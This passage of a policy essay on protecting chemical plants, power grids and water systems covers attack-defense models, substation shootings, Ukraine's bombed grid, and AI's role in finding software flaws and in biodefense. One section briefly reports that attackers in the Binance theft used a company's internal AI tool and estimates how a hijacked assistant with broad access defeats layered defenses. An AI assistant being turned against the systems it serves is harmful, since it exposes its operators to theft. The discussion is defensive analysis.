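CISA has not measured how much the lapse has weakened security, and some companies have probably kept their guards and fences. But companies can't replace the program's vetting, because only the government can check workers against its terrorist watchlist. When CFATS ended, it was vetting about 500,000 people at a cost of roughly $500,000 a year. Over about eight years it found 13 people on the list, at a cost of some $300,000 per match. A match doesn't prove that someone planned an attack, but the cost is low compared with the harm an insider could do at a large plant. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, disagreed, pointing out that the legal framework had expired.

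Guards and inspections protect people only while somebody pays for them. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued in the 1970s that companies should keep smaller stocks or use safer substances, because a chemical that isn't there can't leak. After September 11, 2001, Washington's main sewage plant replaced its chlorine gas with a form of bleach much less dangerous to the surrounding city. Changes like this also protect people from accidents.

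Suppose that guarding a stored chemical costs $200,000 a year, while replacing it costs $1 million once and $50,000 a year afterward. The replacement pays for itself in just under seven years, even before counting any lives saved. Until it lapsed, CFATS gave companies another reason to make such changes, because it classed sites as high-risk mainly by the quantities and concentrations of chemicals they held.

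Some products have no safe substitute, and smaller stocks can mean more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto roads and railways. An attacker can choose another site, so the largest store left near many homes determines how bad the worst attack could be. Removing the largest stores near many homes first therefore makes sense, even if removing smaller ones would be cheaper.

Reducing industrial stocks does not stop a group that makes its own agent, as Aum Shinrikyo did. The defenses that scale best against such a group are those responders can take anywhere, such as masks, antidotes and training to recognize poisoning. These could help many of the injured in an attack like the one in Tokyo. But the people closest to the release may need help within ten minutes, which only people and equipment already at the site can provide.

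## Whether power and water systems can be protected

The United States has tens of thousands of electrical substations, where transformers raise or lower the voltage, and about 50,000 water systems that serve communities year-round. Nobody could guard them all, but most substations supply only the area around them, and operators can often reroute power to that area if one fails. A much smaller number carry so much power that losing several at once could black out a region. Water service is also concentrated, with fewer than a tenth of the systems serving about four-fifths of the people.

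Failures can also spread through a network, because a failed power line's load shifts almost instantly to neighboring lines and can knock them out too. Operators therefore follow a rule called N−1 security, which requires the grid to meet all demand after the loss of any single component. The rule works well against worn-out parts and most storms, but an attacker can strike several components at once.

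### Defending before and after the attack

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, treat such an attack as a contest in three steps. The defender spends a limited budget on protection. The attacker sees the result and strikes where it hurts most. The defender then reroutes and repairs to get as much as possible out of what is left. In symbols, the defender looks for

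min_w max_x min_y C(w, x, y)

Here w is the defender's investment, x is the attack, y is how operators run the damaged system, and C is the resulting cost. Powell's budget models include the investment and the attack but not the operators' response. That response makes a large difference in a network, because the harm from losing one site depends on which others still work.

Brown and his three co-authors, all at the US Naval Postgraduate School, solved the problem for a hypothetical test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker can cut four lines, the defender can make eight invulnerable, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs $1,000.

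| Defense plan | Cost of the worst attack, per hour | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $915,023 | 915 MW |
| Protect the four lines in the worst attack, then the best four others | $538,192 | 538 MW |
| Protect the best eight lines | $421,028 | 421 MW |

Protecting about 12% of the lines more than halves the damage from the worst attack. The best plan leaves two of the four lines from the original attack unprotected, and the attacker no longer targets them, presumably because they mattered mainly in combination with the other two. Requiring the plan to protect all four increases the damage by 28%.

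A ranked list of important sites can therefore mislead. Brown and colleagues point out that a town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the center, but a town with two might station neither there.

They still conclude that the attacker has the advantage, because the targets are many and spread out, and much of the information about them is public. In their model the attacker has perfect knowledge, so a real attacker should do no more damage than the model predicts, provided the defender hasn't underestimated how many sites the attacker can hit.

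Three of the four, Brown, Carlyle and Wood, later applied the model to bioterrorism in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to a 2008 National Academies report. They objected to a government risk assessment in which experts assigned fixed probabilities to each of the attacker's choices, arguing that this makes little sense when the attacker can watch the defender and react.

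Their small numerical example shows how much the third step can reduce damage. With no investment, the expected damage is 10. With a budget of 3, the best investment lowers the worst case to 8 before anyone responds, and the response it makes possible lowers it to 6.5. The responders have to divide their effort because they don't know exactly which attack they face. If they knew, the worst case would fall to 6 by the same figures.

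### When a spare beats a guard

A hypothetical network shows how guards, extra routes and spare parts differ. Suppose a city needs 100 MW of power and gets it through three routes, each with a transformer that can carry 50 MW. The city can lose one route without a blackout. Replacing a destroyed transformer takes 100 weeks, or one week if there is a spare. The table gives total unmet demand in megawatt-weeks, the shortfall in megawatts multiplied by the number of weeks it lasts.

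| Measure | Attacker can destroy two transformers | Attacker can destroy three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Guard one route | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Guard two routes | 0 | 0 |
| Build a fourth route | 0 | 5,000 |
| Keep one spare transformer | 50 | 5,050 |

Guarding one of the three routes does not help against an attacker who can destroy two transformers, because the attacker can target the other two routes. Adding a fourth route prevents the blackout entirely. With a spare transformer, the blackout still happens but ends after a week, which removes 99% of the harm. Against a stronger attacker, only guarding two routes keeps the power on, and only if the guards never fail.

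Another advantage of spares is that cities can share them. If ten cities had networks like this one, guarding two routes in each would mean protecting 20 sites. A shared pool of three spares would restore full power within a week after attacks on two transformers in each of any three cities. But if the attacker hit five cities this way, two of them would be short of power for almost two years.

### Gunfire at American substations

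In April 2013, attackers shot at a substation in California and damaged 17 transformers. Repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million, but operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. In December 2022, gunfire damaged two substations in a North Carolina county, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some of them for four days. An 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine died during the outage, and the authorities ruled her death a homicide.

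The California attack was larger and did far more damage to equipment, but power could still reach customers by other routes. The North Carolina substations were of little importance to the national grid, but the people they served depended on them.

After the California attack, federal regulators ordered a physical security standard for the grid, which they approved in 2014. It requires companies to identify substations whose loss could make the grid unstable or start a cascade of failures, have someone independent check the list, and prepare a security plan for each site. It therefore concentrates protection on the few sites that carry the most risk. After the North Carolina attack, regulators asked the body that writes the standards whether this one should cover more sites. In 2023 the body concluded that the evidence didn't justify expanding it, but proposed clearer rules for assessing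 risk.

That is a reasonable way to prevent a regional collapse, but it does little for a county with weak grid connections. A mobile transformer and backup power for people with medical equipment would probably help such a county more than fences at every substation.

### Spain and Portugal go dark

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, was an accident, but it is one of the best-measured cascading power failures. According to an expert panel of European grid operators, voltage in Spain rose until power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage higher and made more plants disconnect. The whole Iberian grid collapsed within about half a minute of the first large loss. No crew could have intervened in that time, so only automatic controls and preparation could have helped.

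Automatic equipment cut the lines to France, and the rest of Europe kept its power, apart from a small area of southwestern France. Operators restored power using electricity from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. They had Portugal's main network running again in about 12 hours and Spain's in less than 16. Recovery was much faster than it would be after an attack that destroyed transformers, because the equipment was mostly undamaged.

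News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, from causes such as generator fumes, a candle fire and failed breathing equipment. Such counts may be far too low. In a statistical study of the August 2003 blackout, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City, many times the number officials had attributed to the outage. Most of the city had power again within about a day.

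### Ukraine's grid under attack

Ukraine shows how much damage repeated attacks can do to a power system. Russia has bombarded the country's energy system since October 2022. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) cites UN monitors who recorded nine waves of coordinated attacks between March and August 2024. These destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine needs in winter, and killed at least 18 civilians near the strikes. The death toll excludes anyone who died later because heating or medical equipment failed.

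The next table shows Ukraine's generating capacity over time. The first three figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and cover plants whose output operators can adjust. The fourth comes from *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) provides the last figure, which counts conventional power plants. The definitions may differ slightly, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change between any two figures.

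| Time | Available capacity |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | about 38 GW |
| After the first year of war | about 19 GW |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | about 12 GW |
| Before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 GW |
| During that winter | 10.5–12 GW |

Some of the first year's loss came about because Russia occupied power plants. According to the later figures, repair crews restored several gigawatts and Russia destroyed them again.

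Demand peaked at an estimated 18 GW in the winter of 2025–26, and neighboring countries could supply about 2 GW. Without solar and wind power, that left a gap of 4 to 5.5 GW, or between a fifth and a third of demand. Operators managed it with rolling blackouts. In the regions that Stubbe and colleagues tracked, outages averaged almost 12 hours on February 8 and less than two hours a day by early March.

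A nationwide blackout never came. Stubbe and colleagues give much of the credit to air defense around important equipment and to specialized repair crews with spare parts in reserve, who often restored transmission equipment within hours or days. More than 300 energy workers have been killed since 2022. Although the grid survived, heating failed in about half of Kyiv's apartment blocks as temperatures fell to −20 °C, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026).

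Repair time explains much of the difference between power lines and power plants. If a piece of equipment works for an average of U days between strikes and takes D days to repair, it is in service for a share of the time equal to

U / (U + D)

Suppose strikes hit each piece of equipment after 60 days of service. If repairs take four days, the equipment works 94% of the time, but if they take 240 days, it works only 20% of the time. A defender could raise the 20% figure by preventing strikes or by repairing faster. Halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the time in service before each strike.

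Ukraine's electricity supply worsened again in the fall of 2026. DTEK, the country's largest private power company, expects many of the stations hit in recent weeks to stay offline until at least the summer of 2027. The research group DiXi forecasts shortages until the end of March 2027 even without major new strikes, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026). Unmet demand could reach 11–12% of the country's needs, with a shortfall of 6.7 GW at the worst hours. On December 4, round-the-clock outage schedules were in force in most regions.

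### Shields and air defense

One air defense battery can protect many sites. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) calls air defense the best protection for the country's infrastructure. But it is scarce, and DTEK's chief executive said that a single power station had faced dozens of drones, 25 cruise missiles and six or seven ballistic missiles in one barrage.

Local shields help too, but Ukraine hasn't been able to build them everywhere. Only a third of the country's transformers have them, according to *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026). *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* (Helme, 2026) reports that national plans to make heat, water and rail services more resilient were 47% complete on September 1.

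The most thorough protection is to put a substation underground. Stubbe and colleagues roughly estimate that this triples the cost, so they recommend burying only the most important parts of selected sites. For the extra money, a utility could build two more ordinary substations, as long as the land and connecting lines weren't too expensive. In the invented network, two more routes would keep the power on after the loss of any three. Burying two of the original three substations would add twice as much to the cost, but it would work against an attack of any size that couldn't reach underground. Burying equipment makes sense where building another route is impractical or where the attacker can strike repeatedly.

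### Spare transformers

A shared pool of spares works only if it contains the right equipment. Manufacturers build many large transformers to order, so one utility's spare may not fit another's substation. Large transformers weigh 100 to 400 tons, and in the early 2010s the US Department of Energy put the price of one at roughly $2 million to $7.5 million before transport and installation. The president's infrastructure advisory council reported in 2024 that transformer prices had risen by 60% to 80% since 2020 and that large ones took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive.

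At $10 million each, 100 spare transformers would cost $1 billion. That is a lot for one utility but not for the whole American power industry, and US utilities already pool some of their spares. One industry program, set up in 2006, requires members to sell spares to a company hit by a terrorist attack. In 2017, the Department of Energy recommended building on arrangements like this instead of creating a federal stockpile. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the pools are large enough, because that depends on how many spares fit the most important sites, which utilities have good reason to keep confidential.

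Standard designs would make each spare transformer useful in more places. In a 2012 test, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved a prototype made of three smaller units from St. Louis to Houston and had it running in less than a week. Such flexibility may lower efficiency, which matters less in a transformer used only until a permanent one arrives.

Ukraine shows how hard it is to buy spares once attacks start. Stubbe and colleagues describe spare parts for high-voltage transformers and switching equipment as one of the main bottlenecks, because manufacturers worldwide have long waiting lists. They propose expanding production inside Ukraine, though the factories would also need protection.

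### Running in parts, or by hand

Engineers can design a region to disconnect from a failing grid and run on its own power plants. This is called islanding. An island has to balance supply and demand with fewer plants, so it often must cut off some customers immediately. It also needs a plant that can start without outside power.

Several Ukrainian cities have built small versions. One city connected 12.5 MW of small plants that produce both heat and electricity, so that its large boilers could run without the grid during winter peaks. In Kyiv, districts with many small boiler houses coped better than those that relied on large central plants, and districts that depended on a single plant or substation had some of the worst problems.

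Manual operation protects against attacks on control computers. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian companies. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. In 2023, a small water utility in Pennsylvania switched to manual control after hackers disabled one of its devices, and it kept supplying its customers with water.

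In both cases, the utilities had people who knew how to run the equipment without the computers. Automation lets companies employ fewer of these people, so recovery takes longer when crews have to visit every site. If 30 crews have to visit 300 substations and each visit takes two hours, the work takes 20 hours. With ten crews, it takes 60 hours. Manual control also doesn't help with a burned-out transformer, which has to be replaced.

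### Keeping the water running

Water systems need electricity for pumps and treatment, so the best protection for water is often backup power. Kyiv's main water company warned in October 2026 that a city without electricity would have no running water. Its deputy chief, quoted in *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter* (Hürriyet Daily News), predicted an epidemic disaster within three days if the sewers also stopped working.

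Tanks on hills or towers can supply water by gravity for a while, and engineers often size storage to hold about a day's normal use. After that the pumps have to run. A water utility in southern Ukraine combined solar panels with a 205 kWh battery at one installation, and the pumps ran throughout a grid blackout of about 12 hours in January 2026. The panels supplied 344 kWh over 11 winter days, about 17% of the installation's electricity. That implies average use of less than 8 kW, so a full battery could run the pumps for about a day. The example shows that some pumping stations are cheap to protect, though the load is too small to represent a large city's supply. A blackout of several days would require a generator and fuel deliveries.

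Another Ukrainian city merged its water and heating companies so that they could share backup power. The heating plants' generators now help run the water pumps. Sharing requires less equipment, but an attack on the heating plants could also stop the water supply.

If the pipes fail anyway, trucks can deliver enough water for drinking and basic hygiene. Humanitarian agencies plan for at least 15 liters per person a day. A city of a million people would need 15,000 cubic meters a day, or 500 loads in trucks that carry 30 cubic meters each. Neighboring regions might manage that for one city, but ten cities of the same size would need 5,000 loads a day. Trucks also can't supply toilets, firefighting or heating systems that circulate water.

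### When spares and crews run out

A defender keeps enough spare transformers, repair crews and water trucks for a few emergencies, and a large enough attack can cause more than that. In the ten-city example, a pool of three spares has none left for the fourth city. Repair crews can also become targets. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Fix it, get hit again* that, according to Ukraine's energy minister, Russia strikes crews while they work.

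How serious this is depends on the attacker. To use up the three spares and black out a fourth city, an attacker would have to destroy eight transformers, two in each of four cities. A group that can make only eight attempts, each with an independent 50% chance of success, would destroy all eight about 0.4% of the time. Russia can fire another missile when one fails, so Ukraine has little reason to count on odds this low. The calculation also fails when one cause, such as a flaw in software that all the sites use, disables many of them at once.

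Defenders can decide in advance which services will keep their power if they lose more equipment than they can quickly replace. Rolling blackouts have let Ukraine's damaged grid keep operating for years. In February 2021, power plants in Texas were failing during a severe freeze, so grid operators cut power to millions of homes. The cuts prevented a collapse that was about five minutes away and could have lasted weeks, but the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold.

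The Texas deaths show that a partly working grid protects people only if heat, water and medical care continue. Local equipment can do much to maintain these services with little power, but it can't make up the whole shortfall. A Ukrainian pilot program with a budget of about €16 million helps apartment buildings buy backup equipment, mostly batteries and their electronics. Stubbe and colleagues estimate that the full budget could pay for 40 to 45 MW, which is less than 1% of the shortfall DiXi forecasts for the worst hours.

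Covering all of that shortfall at the same price would cost about €2.5 billion, roughly half of the $4.9 billion the World Bank estimated Ukraine needs for urgent energy repairs in 2026. The batteries would also be hard to keep charged, because DiXi expects the country to be short of power for more than two-thirds of the winter's hours. Pumps, hospitals and the heating systems of large buildings should therefore get backup power first, with generators and fuel as well as batteries.

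## Whether AI helps defenders as fast as attackers

Artificial intelligence could ease the coverage problem by letting a small staff examine far more programs, samples and drug candidates than it could by hand. Attackers can use similar models to look for whatever the defenders missed. The best evidence on which side gains more comes from software, where researchers can count the flaws that AI finds and the ones that people repair. Few such measurements exist in biology, despite many plans to use AI there.

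### How AI changes the search for weaknesses

Lohn's 2025 survey concludes that computer conflict has too many aspects for AI simply to favor one side. In one of his examples, an attacker who needs only one success could beat a defender with better AI. The defender's AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while the attacker's finds only a thousand. If the defender missed even one of those thousand, the attacker may have a way in.

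The outcome depends on how many of the same weaknesses the defender's AI and the attacker's AI find. If the defender has fixed 99.9% of all weaknesses and the attacker finds a random thousand, there is about a 63% chance that at least one still works. If the defender's AI is stronger and finds everything the attacker's does, and the defender fixes it all, the chance is zero. Researchers could measure the overlap by running strong and weak models on the same code, which would be more useful to a defender than a ranking of the models.

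Attackers can also choose the easiest targets, such as the hospital or school with the worst defenses. If AI helps people write software faster, the new programs will give attackers new flaws to exploit. But if expert-level AI becomes widely available, a small organization could defend itself about as well as the best-protected companies. Lohn suggests that small organizations might even become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to protect.

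Defenders have an advantage because they design the systems that attackers must enter. They can test a program before putting it online, and can sometimes prove mathematically that it lacks certain flaws. They can also scan their own code with the largest models they can afford, while an intruder inside a network must limit computing and traffic to avoid notice. Defenders lose this last advantage with open-source software, because anyone can copy the code and scan it elsewhere.

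An attack usually has to pass several defenses, so a single flaw is often not enough. But AI is getting better at completing long sequences of steps. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. If AI improves an attacker's odds at every step, the odds that the whole attack succeeds rise much faster than the odds at any single step.

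### What AI tools have found and fixed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest to test whether AI systems could both find and fix software flaws. *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest, reports that the systems had to work without human help on real open-source programs. The organizers planted flaws in the programs to score the results. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Those rates, 86% and 68%, were up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

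The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by second-place Trail of Bits, shows that all 11 were in Java programs. The systems patched none of the six flaws in C, an older language common in operating systems and industrial devices. These numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that success on planted flaws carries over to the software that runs a power plant.

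In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. After a month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

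Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain the code, often as volunteers. The table shows the results from its dashboard for November 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
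| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. As of May, they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, taking two weeks on average for each. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The low share is partly due to timing, since Anthropic sent nearly 2,100 of its 3,225 unreviewed reports after late May, but there are also too few people to check the reports and write patches.

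The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes there, with 15 added since early September while the list of candidates grew by nearly 12,000. In *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The higher figure of 629 includes every flaw for which Anthropic knows that maintainers have released a repair. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products, so both understate the project's benefit.

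VulnCheck's complaint about quality is harder to answer. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not security flaws, rated six as minor and had yet to decide on the other nine. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but reviewed only about 17% of the total. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and so has an interest in the argument, though Anthropic has at least as large an interest in its own figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, accepted that the project was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but distrusted the data because the company had released so few details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

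VulnCheck knows of only two flaws that attackers have used among the 442 published ones it credits to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring about the flaws already public, but it is little evidence about the thousands whose details remain secret.

### Why finding more flaws can make things worse

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model promised that defenders would do better once both sides searched thoroughly. But the model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. Suppose instead that they fix only a share r of them. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the expected number the attacker can use is

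A × (N − rD) / N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws, assuming both sides search equally hard. The last column uses the 12% from Anthropic's open-source reports.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

If defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, then whenever both sides search more, attackers get more usable flaws. AI that helps everyone find flaws therefore helps attackers until repair catches up. The 12% repair rate will probably rise as maintainers work through recent reports, and fixing the most dangerous flaws first would help more than the average rate implies. Still, defenders should probably hire people to write and test repairs before paying for more scans.

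Companies that scan their own code have patched flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with a less powerful Claude model. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software, rather than reporting flaws to volunteers and waiting for a fix. If AI also catches flaws before a program is released, r will matter less because fewer flaws will be left to repair.

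### Why a fix can take longer to install than to write

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Health care organizations take an average of 491 days to patch software, says Jen Roberts of the US health research agency that helped fund the DARPA contest, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. If writing the patch takes another two weeks, AI that wrote it instantly would shorten the total by less than 3%.

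Attackers can use the delay, because a published patch helps them work out what was wrong with the old version. Security researchers also commonly publish a flaw's details about 45 days after a patch appears. If hospitals install patches at a steady rate and take 491 days on average, about 91% would still be exposed when those details come out. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos make such delays more dangerous by reducing the time and cost of turning a known flaw into an attack.

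Defenders have good reasons to patch slowly. A bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers and grounded flights. Patching industrial equipment takes even longer, because a power plant or waterworks may be unable to restart a controller until a planned shutdown. If shutdowns come once a year, operators wait six months on average to install a new patch, even when their staff are ready. Some devices are so old that their makers no longer issue patches.

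Lohn thinks AI may help more with installing updates than with finding flaws, because attackers are already fast and defenders have more room to improve. AI could test whether an update will break anything, or work through a long list of routine installations. The contest and Glasswing figures don't measure this, so the most valuable use of AI for defense may also be one of the least tested. For now, plants that can't patch quickly have to rely on other protection, such as separating their controllers from the internet.

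### When the defender's own AI is the way in

AI tools can also add weaknesses to the systems they are meant to help. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack the FBI blamed on North Korea. Binance said the attackers had used a fake job interview, a tampered programming tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). It has since rebuilt systems and retired credentials linked to the affected engineers (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*).

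Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argues that the internal AI tool was the only new element of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is good evidence that a company's own AI can give attackers another way in, but only weak evidence that AI has made them more skilled.

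An AI assistant is useful partly because it can reach many systems, but that access could also let a single failure defeat several defenses at once, which is called a common-mode failure. Suppose five independent defenses each let through one attempt in ten, so that one in 100,000 passes them all. If attackers can hijack an assistant with access behind all five defenses in one attempt out of 100, the overall risk rises a thousandfold, to about 1%. Lohn adds that people are often a weak point in security, but hackers can't control them directly, so a company that replaces staff with AI may lose some resilience. Giving each assistant access to only a few systems and requiring a person to approve large transfers would limit the damage, but would be less convenient.

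### What biology has so far

Programs to give biological defenders better AI are recent, and most of what they have published describes intentions. OpenAI announced one in May 2026 in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The program offers vetted organizations sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. One early partner, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, wants to screen DNA orders by what a sequence does instead of which known germ it resembles. OpenAI is also giving CEPI, an international funder of epidemic vaccines, access and is working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses AI and simulation to design countermeasures.

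Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the action plan it published the following month, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), reports a measured improvement in any of this work. The plan has five parts: access for defenders, faster countermeasures, early warning, better preparation and response, and measurement of the results. It sets no deadlines or numerical targets. In it, OpenAI acknowledges the main limitation, which is that progress in biology depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinical systems and public trust.

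In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, based at the Atlantic Council, made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its long-term plan. It called for investment in AI to monitor disease, design countermeasures, and trace attacks to their source. The commission also wants secure facilities where experts can test biological AI models before release, and says the United States has invested far too little in such testing. No federal rule requires developers to run these tests.

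RAND's strategy of August 2026 has nine measures, most of which seem aimed at slowing attackers. According to Axios, they would restrict dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse and deter attacks. Steph Guerra, the lead author, is more worried about open biological tools and data from universities than about those that drug companies already keep private. She proposes tiers of access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets but could slow research, including research on defenses. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND workshop that asked 22 participants for ideas and produced preliminary plans for carrying them out.

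On the attackers' side, the commission cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a leading AI model. A group with a better plan would still have to do the laboratory work. Both attackers and defenders have therefore shown the clearest gains in work done at a computer, but it is harder to determine how much that work contributes to the whole task.

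### Which stages of the response AI shortens

If a stage takes up a share s of the total time and AI makes it k times faster, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − s) + s/k

When s is small, even a very large k has little effect. The table breaks down the 573 days from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome to the full vaccination of half the US population, using the fastest vaccine at each step.

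| Stage | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.3% |
| Laboratory work, early trials and preparation for large ones | 196 | 34% |
| Large trials and first authorization | 128 | 22% |
| Further manufacture, delivery and public use | 247 | 43% |

**Detection** comes first. AI now does most of the reviewing of flagged sequences at SecureBio, but collecting, transporting and sequencing the samples still takes days. In December 2019, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital flagged the outbreak in Wuhan about half an hour before a fuller warning from ProMED, a network run by human experts. AI can save a lot of labor in detection, but these cases don't show it saving much time.

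**Design** was already fast for COVID-19 because scientists had studied related viruses for years. AI could save far more time against a pathogen for which nobody has a promising design. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important early step in making a drug. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug for a lung-scarring disease, and says it had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months. Results from a trial of 71 patients appeared about four years later, in 2025.

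The best evidence that AI saves time comes from clinical trials. A vaccine trial can't finish until enough participants have caught the disease. Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and colleagues used machine learning to predict where COVID-19 would spread, so that Johnson & Johnson could test its vaccine there. They estimate that this shortened the large trial by six to eight weeks, or about a third. Pfizer says AI helped it prepare its trial data for analysis in 22 hours, which saved about a month. The 573 days already reflect that saving, so a future defender can't subtract it again. AI can't shorten the weeks that doctors spend watching volunteers for side effects.

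Evidence that AI helps with manufacturing is thinner. AI can help engineers adjust a production process or spot a fault, but it can't supply a missing factory or raw material. If AI halved the time for every stage up to authorization and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall from 573 days to 410. Building spare factories in advance would shorten a part of the delay that faster design can't.

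**Delivery** and **public use** depend mostly on people. Every American adult was eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine by April 19, 2021, but it took another 109 days for half the population to be fully vaccinated, partly because people had to wait between doses and partly because some were reluctant. AI might help with reluctance. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. It's unclear whether such conversations would get many more people vaccinated, and people could also use chatbots to spread false claims about the vaccine.

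Attackers also have physical work to do, and poor laboratory skills may hold them back more than poor planning. But they need to produce only one working agent, while defenders have to make and deliver protection for millions of people. If AI speeds up thinking much more than physical work, a contagious attack favors the attacker, who has less physical work left after the release. This supports Amodei's view that biology is the harder field to defend, though the argument applies less to respirators and filters that people already have.

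### What the United States spends

US biodefense spending is large compared with AI companies' programs but small compared with official estimates of what is needed. In fiscal year 2025, BARDA had about $1.02 billion to develop countermeasures, Project BioShield had $825 million to buy them, and the Strategic National Stockpile had $980 million, for a total of about $2.8 billion. Congress increased BARDA's funding slightly for 2026.

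ASPR estimates that the country needs $66.9 billion for countermeasures from 2025 through 2029, or about $13.4 billion a year. The three funds cover only about a fifth of that, though the comparison is rough because the estimate also includes research at the National Institutes of Health.

As AI makes vaccines easier to design, the limits on testing and manufacturing matter more. If AI produces ten promising vaccines where scientists used to have one, somebody has to pay to test them, and the best one still needs a factory. Free access to a model helps a laboratory that has the staff and equipment to act on its suggestions, but it doesn't replace either. Governments would probably save more time by funding standing trial networks and reserve factories than by funding AI tools that companies already offer to sponsor.

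### Who gets the strongest models first

The main argument for optimism is that defenders can get stronger models before attackers do. AI companies decide who uses their newest systems, and Glasswing and Rosalind Biodefense both give vetted defenders special access. Even a temporary lead can help, because the flaws defenders fix during it stay fixed after attackers get similar models.

Early access also reaches only some defenders. Glasswing had about 200 organizations after its June expansion, while the United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. The partners' repairs also protect others who use their software, so the number of partners understates the coverage. Anthropic also shares the model's results more widely than the model itself. In August 2026, it let business customers scan code with the stronger Mythos 5 without direct access to the model, and committed $35 million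 in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic reorganized its access programs into three tiers in October, but that experts still saw repair as the bottleneck.

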